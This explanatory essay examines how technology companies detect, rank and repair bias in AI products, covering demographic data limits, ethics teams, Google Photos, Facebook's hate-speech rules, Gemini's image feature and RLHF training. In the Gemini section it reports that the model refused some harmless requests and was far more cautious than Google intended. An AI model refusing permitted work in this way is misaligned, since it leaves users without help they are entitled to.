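To compare groups, a team has to know who belongs to each one. Almost everyone Andrus and colleagues interviewed said a lack of demographic data was a major obstacle. Nearly all the companies that collected their own data had users' gender and age. Few had direct access to data on race, except in employment, health care and some financial services, so most made no attempt to test for racial bias. A practitioner at a social media company said people asked where race was whenever the team presented an assessment.

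Privacy law is part of the explanation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include race but not gender or age. Most of the interviewees worked in the United States, but their legal and privacy teams often followed European principles anyway, especially that a company should collect only the data it needs. Lawyers found it safer to avoid collecting special category data, though few interviewees thought the law banned it outright. Fairness teams also had trouble proving that an experimental test was necessary.

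Discrimination law can work in either direction. In the United States, mortgage lenders must record applicants' demographic details, while lenders offering other kinds of credit may hardly collect them at all. Regulators still expect those lenders not to discriminate, so they estimate race from a person's surname and address. In a simplified, invented case with two groups, 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. A particular neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.005% of its white population. For someone with that surname who lives there,

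probability of being Black = (0.30 × 0.02) / (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0.005) ≈ 63%.

Such estimates may be useful for comparing thousands of applicants, but they will be wrong about many individuals. Engineers at the financial companies in the study never saw even these estimates. A separate compliance team tested each finished model and sent it back if it appeared to discriminate. This stops engineers from gaming the test, but it also keeps them from learning much about how their models affect different groups.

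Companies also worry that if they measure a racial gap and have no plan to close it, the measurement could become evidence in a lawsuit. One product manager described lawyers weighing the benefits of testing against the risk of the results leaking or turning up in litigation. A company that never collects the data has less to disclose and can look better as a result, which creates a perverse incentive to know less about its own product.

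Other reasons come from the company's priorities. Some practitioners had to show that better data would improve a business target, and dropped the work if they couldn't. In some of the teams that Madaio and colleagues met, managers wanted evidence of a gap before they would pay for the test that could provide it. Companies also feared a public backlash. One manager imagined users asking why a firm already in trouble over data now wanted to know whether they were Black or white.

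Teams test for bias against the groups they can identify in their data. A manager at a telecoms company said that gender got priority "because we can do something about that". Someone reading that company's test reports might think gender was its main fairness problem, when it was only the one the company had data on.

### Whether companies should collect it

The strongest case for collecting the data is what they can reveal. At one health care organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff found that part of the problem was a lack of information about sepsis in Spanish, which adjusting the model would not fix. They could have missed this if they had removed the language field to avoid discrimination, as a simple fairness policy might require.

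One argument against collecting demographic data is that it can harm the people it describes. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe three risks to individuals: losing privacy, being put in the wrong category, and having a company use sensitive details in ways they never expected. These risks are realistic. After Gender Shades, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photos on the photo-sharing site Flickr, without giving the site's users a chance to agree to the photos' use in face recognition. Some of the practitioners in the interviews weren't confident that their own companies would keep fairness data away from other projects. When a social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves, users generally said no because they wondered what the site would then stop showing them.

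Collecting data can also become a substitute for action. Andrus and colleagues mention the dispute over recording race in responses to COVID-19. Critics argued that without a commitment to reduce health inequalities, the figures would mostly help people blame disadvantaged communities. For such reasons, the researchers don't recommend simply lowering the barriers to collection, even though the practitioners they interviewed badly wanted the data.

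European law has since moved towards allowing these tests. *Art. 4a AI Act* lets providers of high-risk AI systems exceptionally process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The article comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In January, Europe's data protection authorities had asked for such processing to stay narrow and well protected, the National Law Review reported. The new rule makes it harder for companies to use privacy law as an excuse for not testing. But it does not protect them from liability for what they find, and it won't make users trust them with their answers.

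Much of the disagreement is about recording every user's race, but a test often needs much less data. Buolamwini and Gebru used 1,270 public portraits and no customer data to expose large gaps in three products. Some companies in the interviews had collected data on race for individual user studies, with informed consent, payment and strict legal review. This approach suits products such as face or speech recognition, where a paid volunteer can stand in for a user. It helps a lender much less, because the lender needs to know how its real applicants fared. In that case, an independent body could hold the sensitive records and run the comparison, as some researchers propose, but it would have to decide which groups to compare.

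## How ownership and launch schedules decide which bias is fixed

When a test shows that a product fails some users, someone still has to report the fault, and a team has to accept it and put it ahead of other work. If the repair can't be finished before launch, someone with enough authority also has to delay the launch.

### From a test result to the launch date

Suppose a company is six weeks from launching dictation software when a tester finds that it cuts off people who stammer. The bug report form asks her to choose a category. If she picks "accuracy", the report goes to the engineers who trained the model, and they may close it because overall accuracy is on target. If she picks "accessibility", it goes to a specialist who recognizes the problem immediately but can't change the model.

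Each side could honestly think the fault was the other's. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, ethics workers at technology companies describe product teams that treated bias as somebody else's problem and tried to hand off all the work, even when they were the ones who understood the model.

If the engineers do take it on, they will need recordings of people who stammer and someone to transcribe them. The product manager usually controls the time for this and often the money. When a company had set nothing aside for such work, ethics workers sometimes tried to persuade the product team to pay for it from the project's budget.

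Senior leaders set the launch date, often with investors in mind, and neither the tester nor the accessibility specialist can change it. One former engineer who had worked on ethics at a large company said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team in delaying a launch. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article from the university institute that helped fund the research, reports that the manager in charge sometimes refused when an ethics team asked for a delay to fix a problem.

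### How a ranking rule treats small groups

Most software teams know of more faults than they can fix, so they rank them. An invented but plausible rule is

priority = percentage of users affected × severity on a scale from 1 to 10.

The dictation software also puts capital letters in the wrong places for 5% of users, a mild nuisance with a severity of 2. Cutting people off affects only 0.5% of users but makes the product useless to them, so its severity is 10.

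Wrong capitals: 5 × 2 = 10

Cutting people off: 0.5 × 10 = 5

The nuisance gets twice the priority of the fault the tester reported. Arguing about severity won't help her, because the fault she reported already has the highest possible severity rating. Any fault that affects 5% of users scores at least 5, so one that affects 0.5% can at most tie with it.

The gap can widen when the time each fix takes is counted. If the capitals take one week to fix and the stammering problem takes eight, the capitals score 10 per week of work and the stammering problem scores about 0.6.

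A fault with a low rank may also never be fixed. If the team fixes four faults before each release, and users always report at least four new ones that score above 5 before the next, the team will never get to the stammering problem. This can happen even though the problem stays on the list and nobody decided to leave it alone.

Such a rule makes sense because it directs engineers to the faults that bother the most people. Without one, a company might spend a year on something that affects three customers. The company could instead use the percentage affected within the worst-hit group. If people who stammer are 1% of users and the software cuts off half of them, that fault scores 50 × 10 = 500, while the capitals fault, which annoys every group equally, still scores 10. But the company must already have listed people who stammer as a group, and almost any fault that ruins the product for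 a handful of people will now go to the top. Choosing between the two rules means deciding whether it is worse to annoy many people slightly or to leave a few with a product they can't use.

### Ethics policies and what teams do

Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart (who worked at Google) and Riitta Katila contacted more than 150 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and interviewed 25. Most of the interviewees were current or former members of responsible-AI teams, which companies set up to deal with bias and other harms. Their employers had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand staff. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

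Ali and colleagues' main finding is decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what its teams do. The idea comes from 1970s research on organisations, and they illustrate it with a school. A principal can announce a policy to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Even if they do, the pupils may not learn any more. Similarly, an AI company can publish fairness principles that its product teams ignore, or make every team fill in a fairness form that changes no products.

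The ethics workers described their colleagues as mostly agreeable, and those colleagues said they were happy to help. Problems arose when helping would take time, which the interviewees attributed to three features of their companies.

Product teams prioritized launches and often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before its release, when a serious change would mean missing the deadline. The ethics staff interviewed had much better experiences when they joined at the design stage, because the team could still change direction easily.

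Ethics was also hard to quantify. Companies judged teams by measures such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions depended on those measures. James, an intern at a company that made money by keeping users engaged, worked on whether to slow down parts of the product that might do harm. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving those parts alone than by slowing them down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems weren't well suited to producing it, so the company kept putting engagement first.

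The third obstacle was frequent reorganisation. James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried. Reorganisations did particular damage to ethics work because most ethics workers had no power to require anything and relied on people they knew. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, for example, would find out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting his results to it.

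Ethics workers put the most effort into teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't, so the least interested teams may have received the least scrutiny. Two products with the same bias could therefore be treated differently because of the personalities involved.

Speaking up could also be risky. Dave had started the AI ethics work at one company, but he left because he expected to become, in effect, an unprotected whistleblower. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades* and whose departure from Google had made headlines. If people expect to suffer for reporting faults, a company's list of known faults will omit some that its staff know about.

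Nearly all of this comes from people whose recommendations had been rejected, and a product manager might remember the same meetings differently. Ali and colleagues also didn't follow any fault from discovery to repair or test any company's model. Their study is good evidence of how ethics staff experience these companies, but we can't use it to work out what share of known biases go unrepaired.

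### The unofficial work that fills the gaps

Some biases get attention anyway because employees do work nobody assigned them. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 data scientists, designers, product managers and other practitioners from 17 companies. They interviewed 17 of them, then held five workshops with six of the interviewees and the six remaining participants.

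Much of this work involved helping people in different professions understand each other. Data scientists tended to look at a model's outputs, while designers and product managers knew more about what upset customers but couldn't always turn it into a test. One product manager used regular meetings to review the model's false positives and false negatives with the team and agree on what each would mean for users. A machine learning engineer at a small consultancy wrote a free crash course on fairness in their spare time, and the company later gave it to every new employee.

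Other practitioners added fairness work to processes their companies already required, which Deng and colleagues call piggybacking. One data scientist had written a checklist to help teams look for racial bias, but the company had rejected it several times. A colleague suggested adding the fairness questions to the ten-question privacy assessment that every team had to complete before launching a product. This worked, and people from other teams got in touch because they wanted to work on fairness too.

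In this episode, the questions were much the same as before, but their ownership had moved to a process that could delay a launch. The episode doesn't show whether anyone changed a model after answering them.

The product manager who went through false positives and false negatives in team meetings also scored features from 1 to 10. A feature got a low score if it came without a fairness analysis or an explanation of how the model worked. Engineers "just don't like low scores", the manager said. As the manager described it, though, a team could raise its score by adding an analysis, even if the analysis showed that the model was biased.

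Ali and colleagues describe a related tactic. Kate, who had held ethics roles at several companies, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and offered instead to help them make a better product. That gets a bias onto the list of quality problems, which the team will take seriously. But the team then has to rank it against every other quality problem, and under a rule like the one for the dictation software, they will usually put other problems ahead of a bias against a small group.

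Most of the organisations didn't count this work in annual reviews, and some colleagues expected it to be quick. When one designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether the last one hadn't given them the answer. So the work tends to fall on a few motivated people, and it may stop when they leave or get tired of it.

All 23 participants had already worked on fairness, and most were at large companies. Those who had added fairness work to existing privacy reviews all worked at firms with at least 25,000 employees, and a start-up may have no such reviews.

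### Teams that have never had a fairness specialist

For a later study, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. Their invitations asked for experience with AI and didn't mention fairness, so they reached people with no special interest in the subject. Most participants worked in teams of four to 12 people. The researchers didn't systematically record company size, so some of these teams may have been part of very large firms.

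Many participants initially confused fairness with accuracy. One researcher said that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, but an average like that can hide poor accuracy for a particular group. Another participant said he had never heard of fairness before. The interviewers then explained the idea, so later answers partly reflect that explanation.

Ten of the 26 participants said their organisation kept no official record of fairness requirements. One explained that everything happened through internal meetings. If nobody writes down that a model has to work for people with dark skin, a tester who finds that it doesn't has no requirement to cite when asking for more time. Only four said managers or other authorities helped to interpret fairness requirements, while nine mentioned technical and subject experts.

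In teams like these, engineers may settle a fairness problem without anyone else hearing about it. A data scientist in telecommunications had too few examples of customers with incomes above $10 million to model them, so he treated them as outliers, unusual cases that an analyst sets aside. Few people will worry about leaving out those customers, but a team could do the same with a small ethnic minority. The team would then drop the fairness problem from its list because its data no longer included those people.

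Some teams had the means to act. An engineer whose company had too few pictures of women and dark-skinned people said the company had its own staff to create and label more.

When Boufaied and colleagues asked what made fairness difficult, 12 people mentioned data, four mentioned unclear definitions or measures, and only one mentioned time. Yet they also report that fairness was often given lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features, and Ali's interviewees talked constantly about deadlines. These findings seem to conflict, but they are compatible if engineers see a shortage of data as the obstacle and don't ask why nobody gave them time to collect more.

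These complaints are fairly old. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, based on 35 interviews and a survey of 267 practitioners, found that practitioners wanted help with collecting data and checking products, while researchers concentrated on correcting algorithms. Boufaied and colleagues cite that paper and a 2021 study by Rakova and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people, among the studies in which business goals came first and fairness got attention when time allowed. Both studies describe companies before ChatGPT, so they show how long the problem has existed better than how common it is now.

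### Reorganisations in 2026

In August 2026, Google decided to move its AI Responsibility team of about 90 people, which reviews its models, from DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

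Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, replied that it would keep its headcount, its computing resources and its access to DeepMind, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article by Darth Sahara (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Google said that combining its safety and responsibility teams would give them more influence over its products.

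Reviewers outside the laboratory could find it easier to object because they don't report to the people whose launch they might delay. But they may hear about a model later, and late consultation was one of the main complaints in Ali's interviews. Their new division also has its own interest in how governments see the company.

OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving in July 2026, and an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The Financial Times reported that the company had also disbanded its preparedness team that month, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An executive who runs both research and safety has the authority to change a model early, but has to weigh a delay against their own research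 targets.

These changes show that reorganisation is still normal for people who review models, even when the risks are much larger than a biased product. Google's team assesses risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically, and OpenAI's preparedness team deals with catastrophic risks. The changes therefore provide little direct evidence about bias.

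### The managers' case

Managers have reasonable answers to much of this criticism. Siva, a director at a large technology company who didn't work on ethics, told Ali that small teams can't keep auditing every product. In a hypothetical example, if a careful review takes one person two weeks, five reviewers who each work 46 weeks a year can complete 5 × 46 / 2 = 115 reviews. A company with 400 launches a year would have to release 285 without a review.

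Such a company has to decide which launches matter most. Some companies in Ali's study did this with a short assessment at the start of each project that sent sensitive uses to a committee, but only a small minority of interviewees described such a process. Some ethics workers concentrated instead on automated tools that product teams would find easy to use. A tool could check all 400 products, but only for the groups and faults that somebody had programmed it to detect.

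Managers also lack a clear standard. When one ethics worker recommended software for comparing a model's results across groups, engineers asked him whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. He often couldn't say, and the law didn't set one either. Without a threshold, a manager who delays a launch until the model is "fair" can't tell anyone when the delay will end. Many of the ethics workers wanted regulation partly because it would give them a number or a rule to work towards, though some worried that a single rule for every company would make matters worse.

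Delaying a launch also has drawbacks, including for users. Live captions, for example, might get 95% of words right for most speakers and 80% for people with a certain accent. If nobody has captions now, delaying the launch six months to close the gap would leave both groups worse off in the meantime. Some of Ali's interviewees asked whether a company should release a product that helps everyone but helps some groups more, and they did not agree on an answer.

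This argument depends on the worse-served group still gaining something from the product. Captions that are 80% right may be better than none, but a hiring model that underrates the same group leaves them worse off than if the company had never launched it, because every place it wrongly denies them goes to someone else. The argument also assumes that the company will fix the fault after launch, but by then the fault is back on the ranked list and may stay there unfixed.

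Siva's own example gives little support to the managers' position. He said that because his company was well managed, he had never needed to consult its fairness team and had never seen a fairness problem near or after a launch. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

### Unwilling or unable

A company may leave a bias in place because its leaders don't care enough to fix it or because its staff can't. The interviews contain evidence of both, but the two are hard to separate because leaders also decide how much staff and money a team gets. James's company, for example, demanded proof of harm but gave his team poor tools for finding it. From his position the problem was a lack of resources, but someone above him had decided what to fund.

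Some product managers may also be unaware that their company has a responsible-AI team, which would be a simpler explanation than that they refuse its advice. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, a tiny sample, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

Quick repairs would be a useful test of whether a company leaves biases unfixed because it lacks the means to fix them. Lack of means is a poor explanation if the company ignores a bias that engineers agree on how to fix in two days. It becomes much more likely if the company makes the quick repairs and leaves only those that need a year of new data. Researchers could also see what happens after a company supplies what its staff say they are missing. Engineers who ask for a threshold and then meet it were probably sincere, but if they keep missing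 it without consequences, the lack of a clear standard wasn't the real obstacle.

The privacy form is the closest thing to such a test in these studies, but it supports two explanations. The company already made every team answer privacy questions before a launch, so it could have done the same for fairness, which suggests that it had lacked the will. But adding questions to an existing form takes far less work than setting up a new review, so the company may have turned down the original checklist because of the extra work.

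Researchers could make a better comparison using a company's own records of faults and launches. They could match each known bias with an ordinary bug that was about as severe, affected about as many people and would have taken about as much work to fix, then count how often managers delayed a launch for each. If managers delayed launches equally often, biases would be going unfixed because of the same shortage of time that affects other bugs. If they delayed launches for the ordinary bugs but not for the biases, limited staff and tight schedules couldn't explain the difference, although unclear standards still might. None of the three interview studies made this comparison.

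## How companies repair bias after a public complaint

A fault that ranked low before a launch can become a company's most urgent one once users post screenshots of it. Staff then have to decide, often within days, what sort of fault it is, and that decision largely determines what they change. This has happened at both Google and Facebook, and journalists later checked how some of the repairs had turned out.

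### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google's Photos app, released in May 2015, grouped pictures by what was in them so users could search by typing a word. A couple of months later, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, and its executive Yonatan Zunger announced that the team had removed the label from its database, according to PhoneArena's *Google Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes*. He said Google was also working on longer-term fixes.

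*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of fault demeaning, because racists have long likened Black people to gorillas. The insult requires both the word and the picture, so a company can prevent it by removing either one, as Google did when it removed the word.

WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that the block was still in place. In a test on 40,000 images, Google Photos found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". A spokesperson confirmed that Google had blocked all four words. The app still found baboons and orangutans, as well as colobus monkeys if the user left out the word "monkey".

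Five years later the block seemed to have grown. *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) tried 44 images, a much smaller collection. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos, but it now missed the baboons and orangutans as well as the gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys. Apple's app also failed to find most primates, and Apple declined to comment. Google's spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Google had promised longer-term fixes in 2015, but it was now defending the block as justified.

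By then Google's software could probably recognise a gorilla. When the reporters gave a picture of one to Google Lens, a tool that searches the web from a photo, it didn't name the animal but brought up images of other gorillas.

Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the original system on too few photos of Black people, and that too few staff had tried the feature before launch. If they are right, more varied photos should have helped, and Google says it has diversified its image collections. But users can't check whether it did help, because the app no longer gives the answer that would reveal a mistake.

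Blocking a word also does nothing about confusions that involve other words. PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025) describes how Apple's app confused a family's late grandmother, a Black woman born in Ghana, with their late dog. This is one family's experience, but blocking the names of apes would not have prevented the error.

We don't know whether Google's block is still in place. Since the 2023 test, Google has added Ask Photos, an opt-in conversational search, so even if the block in the old search is unchanged, it might not apply to everyone.

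### Facebook's protected categories

*Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017) described a rule in the documents that Facebook used to train its human reviewers. Under this rule, reviewers deleted attacks on "protected categories", a list that covered race and ethnicity, sex and gender identity, sexual orientation, religion, national origin, and serious illness or disability. A group with two traits was protected only if both were on the list.

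One training slide included a question about which group the rule protected: female drivers, black children or white men. The correct answwas white men, because race and sex were both protected traits, while age and driving were not.

Under this rule, a post attacking a group could escape deletion by targeting only part of that group. The US congressman Clay Higgins called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left the post up because the word "radicalized" limited the target to a subset of Muslims. When the Boston poet Didi Delgado wrote that all white people are racist, Facebook deleted her post and disabled her account for seven days.

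Facebook didn't design the rule to produce this result. Staff had thought that some subsets, such as female drivers, weren't especially sensitive, and they allowed speech by default. The company also wanted a single standard that reviewers could apply consistently around the world.

After the article came out, Facebook added age to the list, according to ProPublica's *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*. That protected black children but not poor children or Indian taxi drivers, because the company kept the rule about subsets. Reviewers also made mistakes that rewriting the rule wouldn't have corrected. When ProPublica asked about 49 decisions that readers had disputed, Facebook admitted that 22 were wrong.

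In mid-2019 Facebook began letting software delete hate speech without a human looking first. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly reported in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (2020) that the software was "race-blind", so it treated "White people are stupid" like a racist or antisemitic slur. Black users who described discrimination often had to mention white people, and the software often removed their posts.

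In 2021 The Washington Post published more from the company's internal documents. According to one from April 2020, roughly 90% of the "hate speech" subject to removal consisted of expressions of contempt, inferiority or disgust directed at white people and men, though the period this figure covers is unclear. In 2019, 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful was directed at Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people. The two percentages measure different things and come from different sets of posts, but those differences probably don't explain such a large mismatch.

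Facebook's researchers traced the problem partly to the race-blind rules. The company had also stopped the software from automatically deleting many slurs, because it couldn't easily tell when people used them in a friendly way within their own community. Mild insults such as "men are pigs" were also more common than the worst abuse, so the software found more of them. The first two causes were company decisions, while the third also depended on what people wrote.

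Civil rights groups had been complaining for years. Rashad Robinson, who led Color of Change, said that Facebook dismissed their cases as "isolated incidents" or "anecdotal" and asked for data. Yet Laura Murphy, who led an independent civil rights audit for the company, said Facebook told her it didn't record which protected groups hate speech targeted. But its researchers had been collecting such figures. As long as staff filed each complaint as a one-off mistake, nobody had to ask whether the rule was at fault.

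### What Facebook changed in 2020

The researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users rated worst, five were about Black people and two about LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. In December 2019 the researchers proposed that the software should automatically delete hate speech only against the five groups for which users considered it most harmful: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. It would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could still report everything else.

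Facebook executives rejected most of the plan in February 2020. The Washington Post's sources said Joel Kaplan, the head of global public policy, and others feared criticism for protecting some groups over others, and a document prepared for Kaplan mentioned likely objections from "conservative partners". Facebook's spokesman said Kaplan objected because the software would have stopped deleting other kinds of hate speech. This explanation had some basis, since the plan would have ended automatic deletion of contemptuous comments about women or Mexicans.

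The executives approved a narrower change. Facebook scored types of attack by the harm they were thought to do, and it put contempt for "Whites", "men" and "Americans" in a "low-sensitivity" class. These attacks still broke the rules and users could report them, but the software stopped deleting them automatically. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that this reduced deletions by roughly 10,000 a day.

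Some of those 10,000 were presumably posts about racism that should never have been deleted, and others were real abuse that now stayed up until someone complained. But deleting fewer insults to men doesn't help the software find more slurs against Black people. As an invented example, suppose the software deletes 9,000 attacks on white people and men and 1,000 on minorities, then stops deleting 6,000 of the first kind. Attacks on minorities rise from 10% of its deletions (1,000 of 10,000) to 25% (1,000 of 4,000), although minorities get no more protection than before. Facebook said it was also working on detecting the most serious attacks, so its overall results may have been better than in this example.

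Black users were still complaining in late 2020. Some had learned to write "wipipo" for "white people" to get past the software.

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025 and renamed them "hateful conduct." Schneider (2025) compared the old and new texts in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* and found that the new rules explicitly allowed allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Five years earlier, LGBTQ people had been among the groups Facebook's staff most wanted to protect. Meta also decided to concentrate its automated systems on illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and to rely more on users to report the rest (Fortune, 2025). It thus applied much more widely the low-sensitivity treatment that Facebook had given to insults about men in 2020.

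The consequences are disputed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) credits the new approach with halving enforcement mistakes in the United States. Over the same quarter, Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. A company that deletes less will usually make fewer wrongful deletions, but it may also miss more abuse. Hutchinson's *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (2026) reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta denies that its changes fuelled a rise in antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

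### Gemini's historical scenes

The fault in Gemini, Google's chatbot, came from an attempt to avoid bias. In February 2024, Google added a feature that could create images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that it produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to show white people. Within three weeks of the launch, Google had switched off all images of people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Users who ask for a picture of football players, or of someone walking a dog, may well want that. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

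The missing step was to classify requests by how they treat ethnicity. "Someone walking a dog" leaves it open, "a white veterinarian with a dog" states it, and a request for a Viking mostly implies it. A team that tested only requests that leave ethnicity open would have seen the variety it wanted and concluded that the tuning worked. Raghavan doesn't say which requests Google tested, or whether "tuning" meant further training or instructions added to what users typed.

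Google also described the fault differently in public and to its staff. In public, Raghavan called the images inaccurate and "embarrassing and wrong", and reminded readers that all such models sometimes make mistakes. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that the responses had "shown bias", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). He promised better launch processes and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product misbehave. Pichai's description seems more accurate, because a chatbot can invent a fact without anyone intending it, but these images of Vikings resulted from an adjustment that Google's staff had made.

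Switching the feature off also blocked acceptable pictures, such as one of a Black teacher in a classroom, which Raghavan said users should be able to get. That restriction has evidently ended. *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos* (Marzan, 2025) announced that Google had added Gemini's image-editing model to Google Photos by November 2025, and the model would be of little use there if it couldn't edit pictures of people. This doesn't show how well the current model depicts history.

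### How much of the fault was the company's

Of these cases, Gemini gives the strongest evidence that company practice produces bias, because a deliberate adjustment produced the historical errors. Facebook's rule explains why it protected white men but not black children, but the software's results also depended on which insults were common. Google Photos looks most like a data problem, although Google chose the data and decided how many people would try the app before launch.

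Bano and Zowghi (2026) argue that technical fixes treat bias as a property of the model, when much of it comes from outside the model. Their argument fits Facebook's case well, since better software would only have enforced the race-blind rule more efficiently. It fits Gemini's less well, because Google's staff had thought about who appears in pictures and still made an error that a wider set of test requests might have caught.

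We know much less about the reasoning behind these repairs than about CarCorp's credit scores, where a researcher worked alongside the team. Google was defending itself against criticism when it gave its accounts. The Facebook documents are more revealing, but the leakers chose which ones to release, and the two accounts of Kaplan's motives come from anonymous insiders and a spokesman. An ethnographer in the February 2020 meeting could have noted which objection came first and whether anyone proposed adding women and Mexicans to the list.

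### The case for blunt repairs

Blocking a label stops the insult immediately, while retraining a model takes time and may not work completely. Suppose Google Photos held 10 billion pictures of Black people, and an excellent new model mistook the person for a gorilla in only one of every 100 million. It would still mislabel 100 pictures. Blocking the label reduces that number to zero, but some users can then no longer search for the gorillas in their zoo photos.

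Margaret Mitchell, who helped found Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while" for this reason. I think she was right about the first few years, because hardly anyone needs the label and the harm was severe.

 The harder question is what happens after that.

Whether a block is the right repair depends on who uses the product. Katzman and colleagues point out that a social media company might remove tags to avoid demeaning people, while developers of a tool that describes pictures to blind users might decide that omissions do more harm than occasional mistakes. A sighted user can scroll through the zoo photos to find the gorilla, but a blind user may have only the description. Removing tags for groups of people can also erase those groups from the results.

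*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) mentions a narrower repair: raising the threshold for naming an animal when a picture also shows people. Users could then still find gorillas in pictures without people. But the repair depends on the software recognizing that a person is present, and in 2015 it misidentified the people.

A blunt repair can also stay in place after the reason for it has gone. Once Google had blocked the "gorilla" label, the remaining fault no longer embarrassed anyone, so Google had very little reason to restore the label. Most ways of ranking faults before a release would have given it low priority. Switching off Gemini's pictures of people, by contrast, disabled a feature that Google was promoting, and every user who asked for a picture of a person would notice, so Google had a strong commercial reason to finish that repair.

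## How written rules and rating instructions shape bias in language models

Google stopped its Photos app from calling people gorillas by removing the label "gorilla". That kind of fix rarely works for a chatbot, which writes answers to questions on almost any subject, so its makers have to describe in advance what a good answer looks like. They do much of this in a behaviour policy, a written description of how the model should answer.

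OpenAI has published its behaviour policy, the Model Spec, since 2024. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the policy contains a fairly small set of hard rules that users can't override and a larger set of defaults that they can. Objectivity is a default, so a user can explicitly ask for a different point of view, but the model shouldn't drift towards one just because of the tone of the conversation. Most users probably never change a default, so the people who write the defaults decide how the model treats those users.

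### From a written rule to an answer

A written policy affects a model only when people or AI systems use it to judge answers. In its original announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI said it planned to give the Spec to researchers and "AI trainers" as guidelines for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, raters judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they liked more common. CBS News describes developers writing detailed manuals that people or AI systems use to evaluate a chatbot's answers.

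Suppose raters compare two answers to the same question, A and B. In a common version of the method, a second program learns to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices:

share of raters who prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If 80% of them prefer A, its score has to be about 1.39 higher than B's. The company then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it answered before. If the training worked perfectly, the result would be

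new odds of A against B = old odds × e^(1.39 / penalty).

Suppose the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often. With a penalty of 1, the odds become 4 to 1, and it gives answer A 80% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With a penalty of 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1, and it gives A 94% of the time. B then makes up only 6% of the answers even though a fifth of the raters preferred it and nobody decided to suppress it.

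In the formula, ratings multiply the probability that the model already gave each answer, so they can't make the model give an answer whose probability was zero. The training data largely determine which answers are possible, and the ratings change how common each one is.

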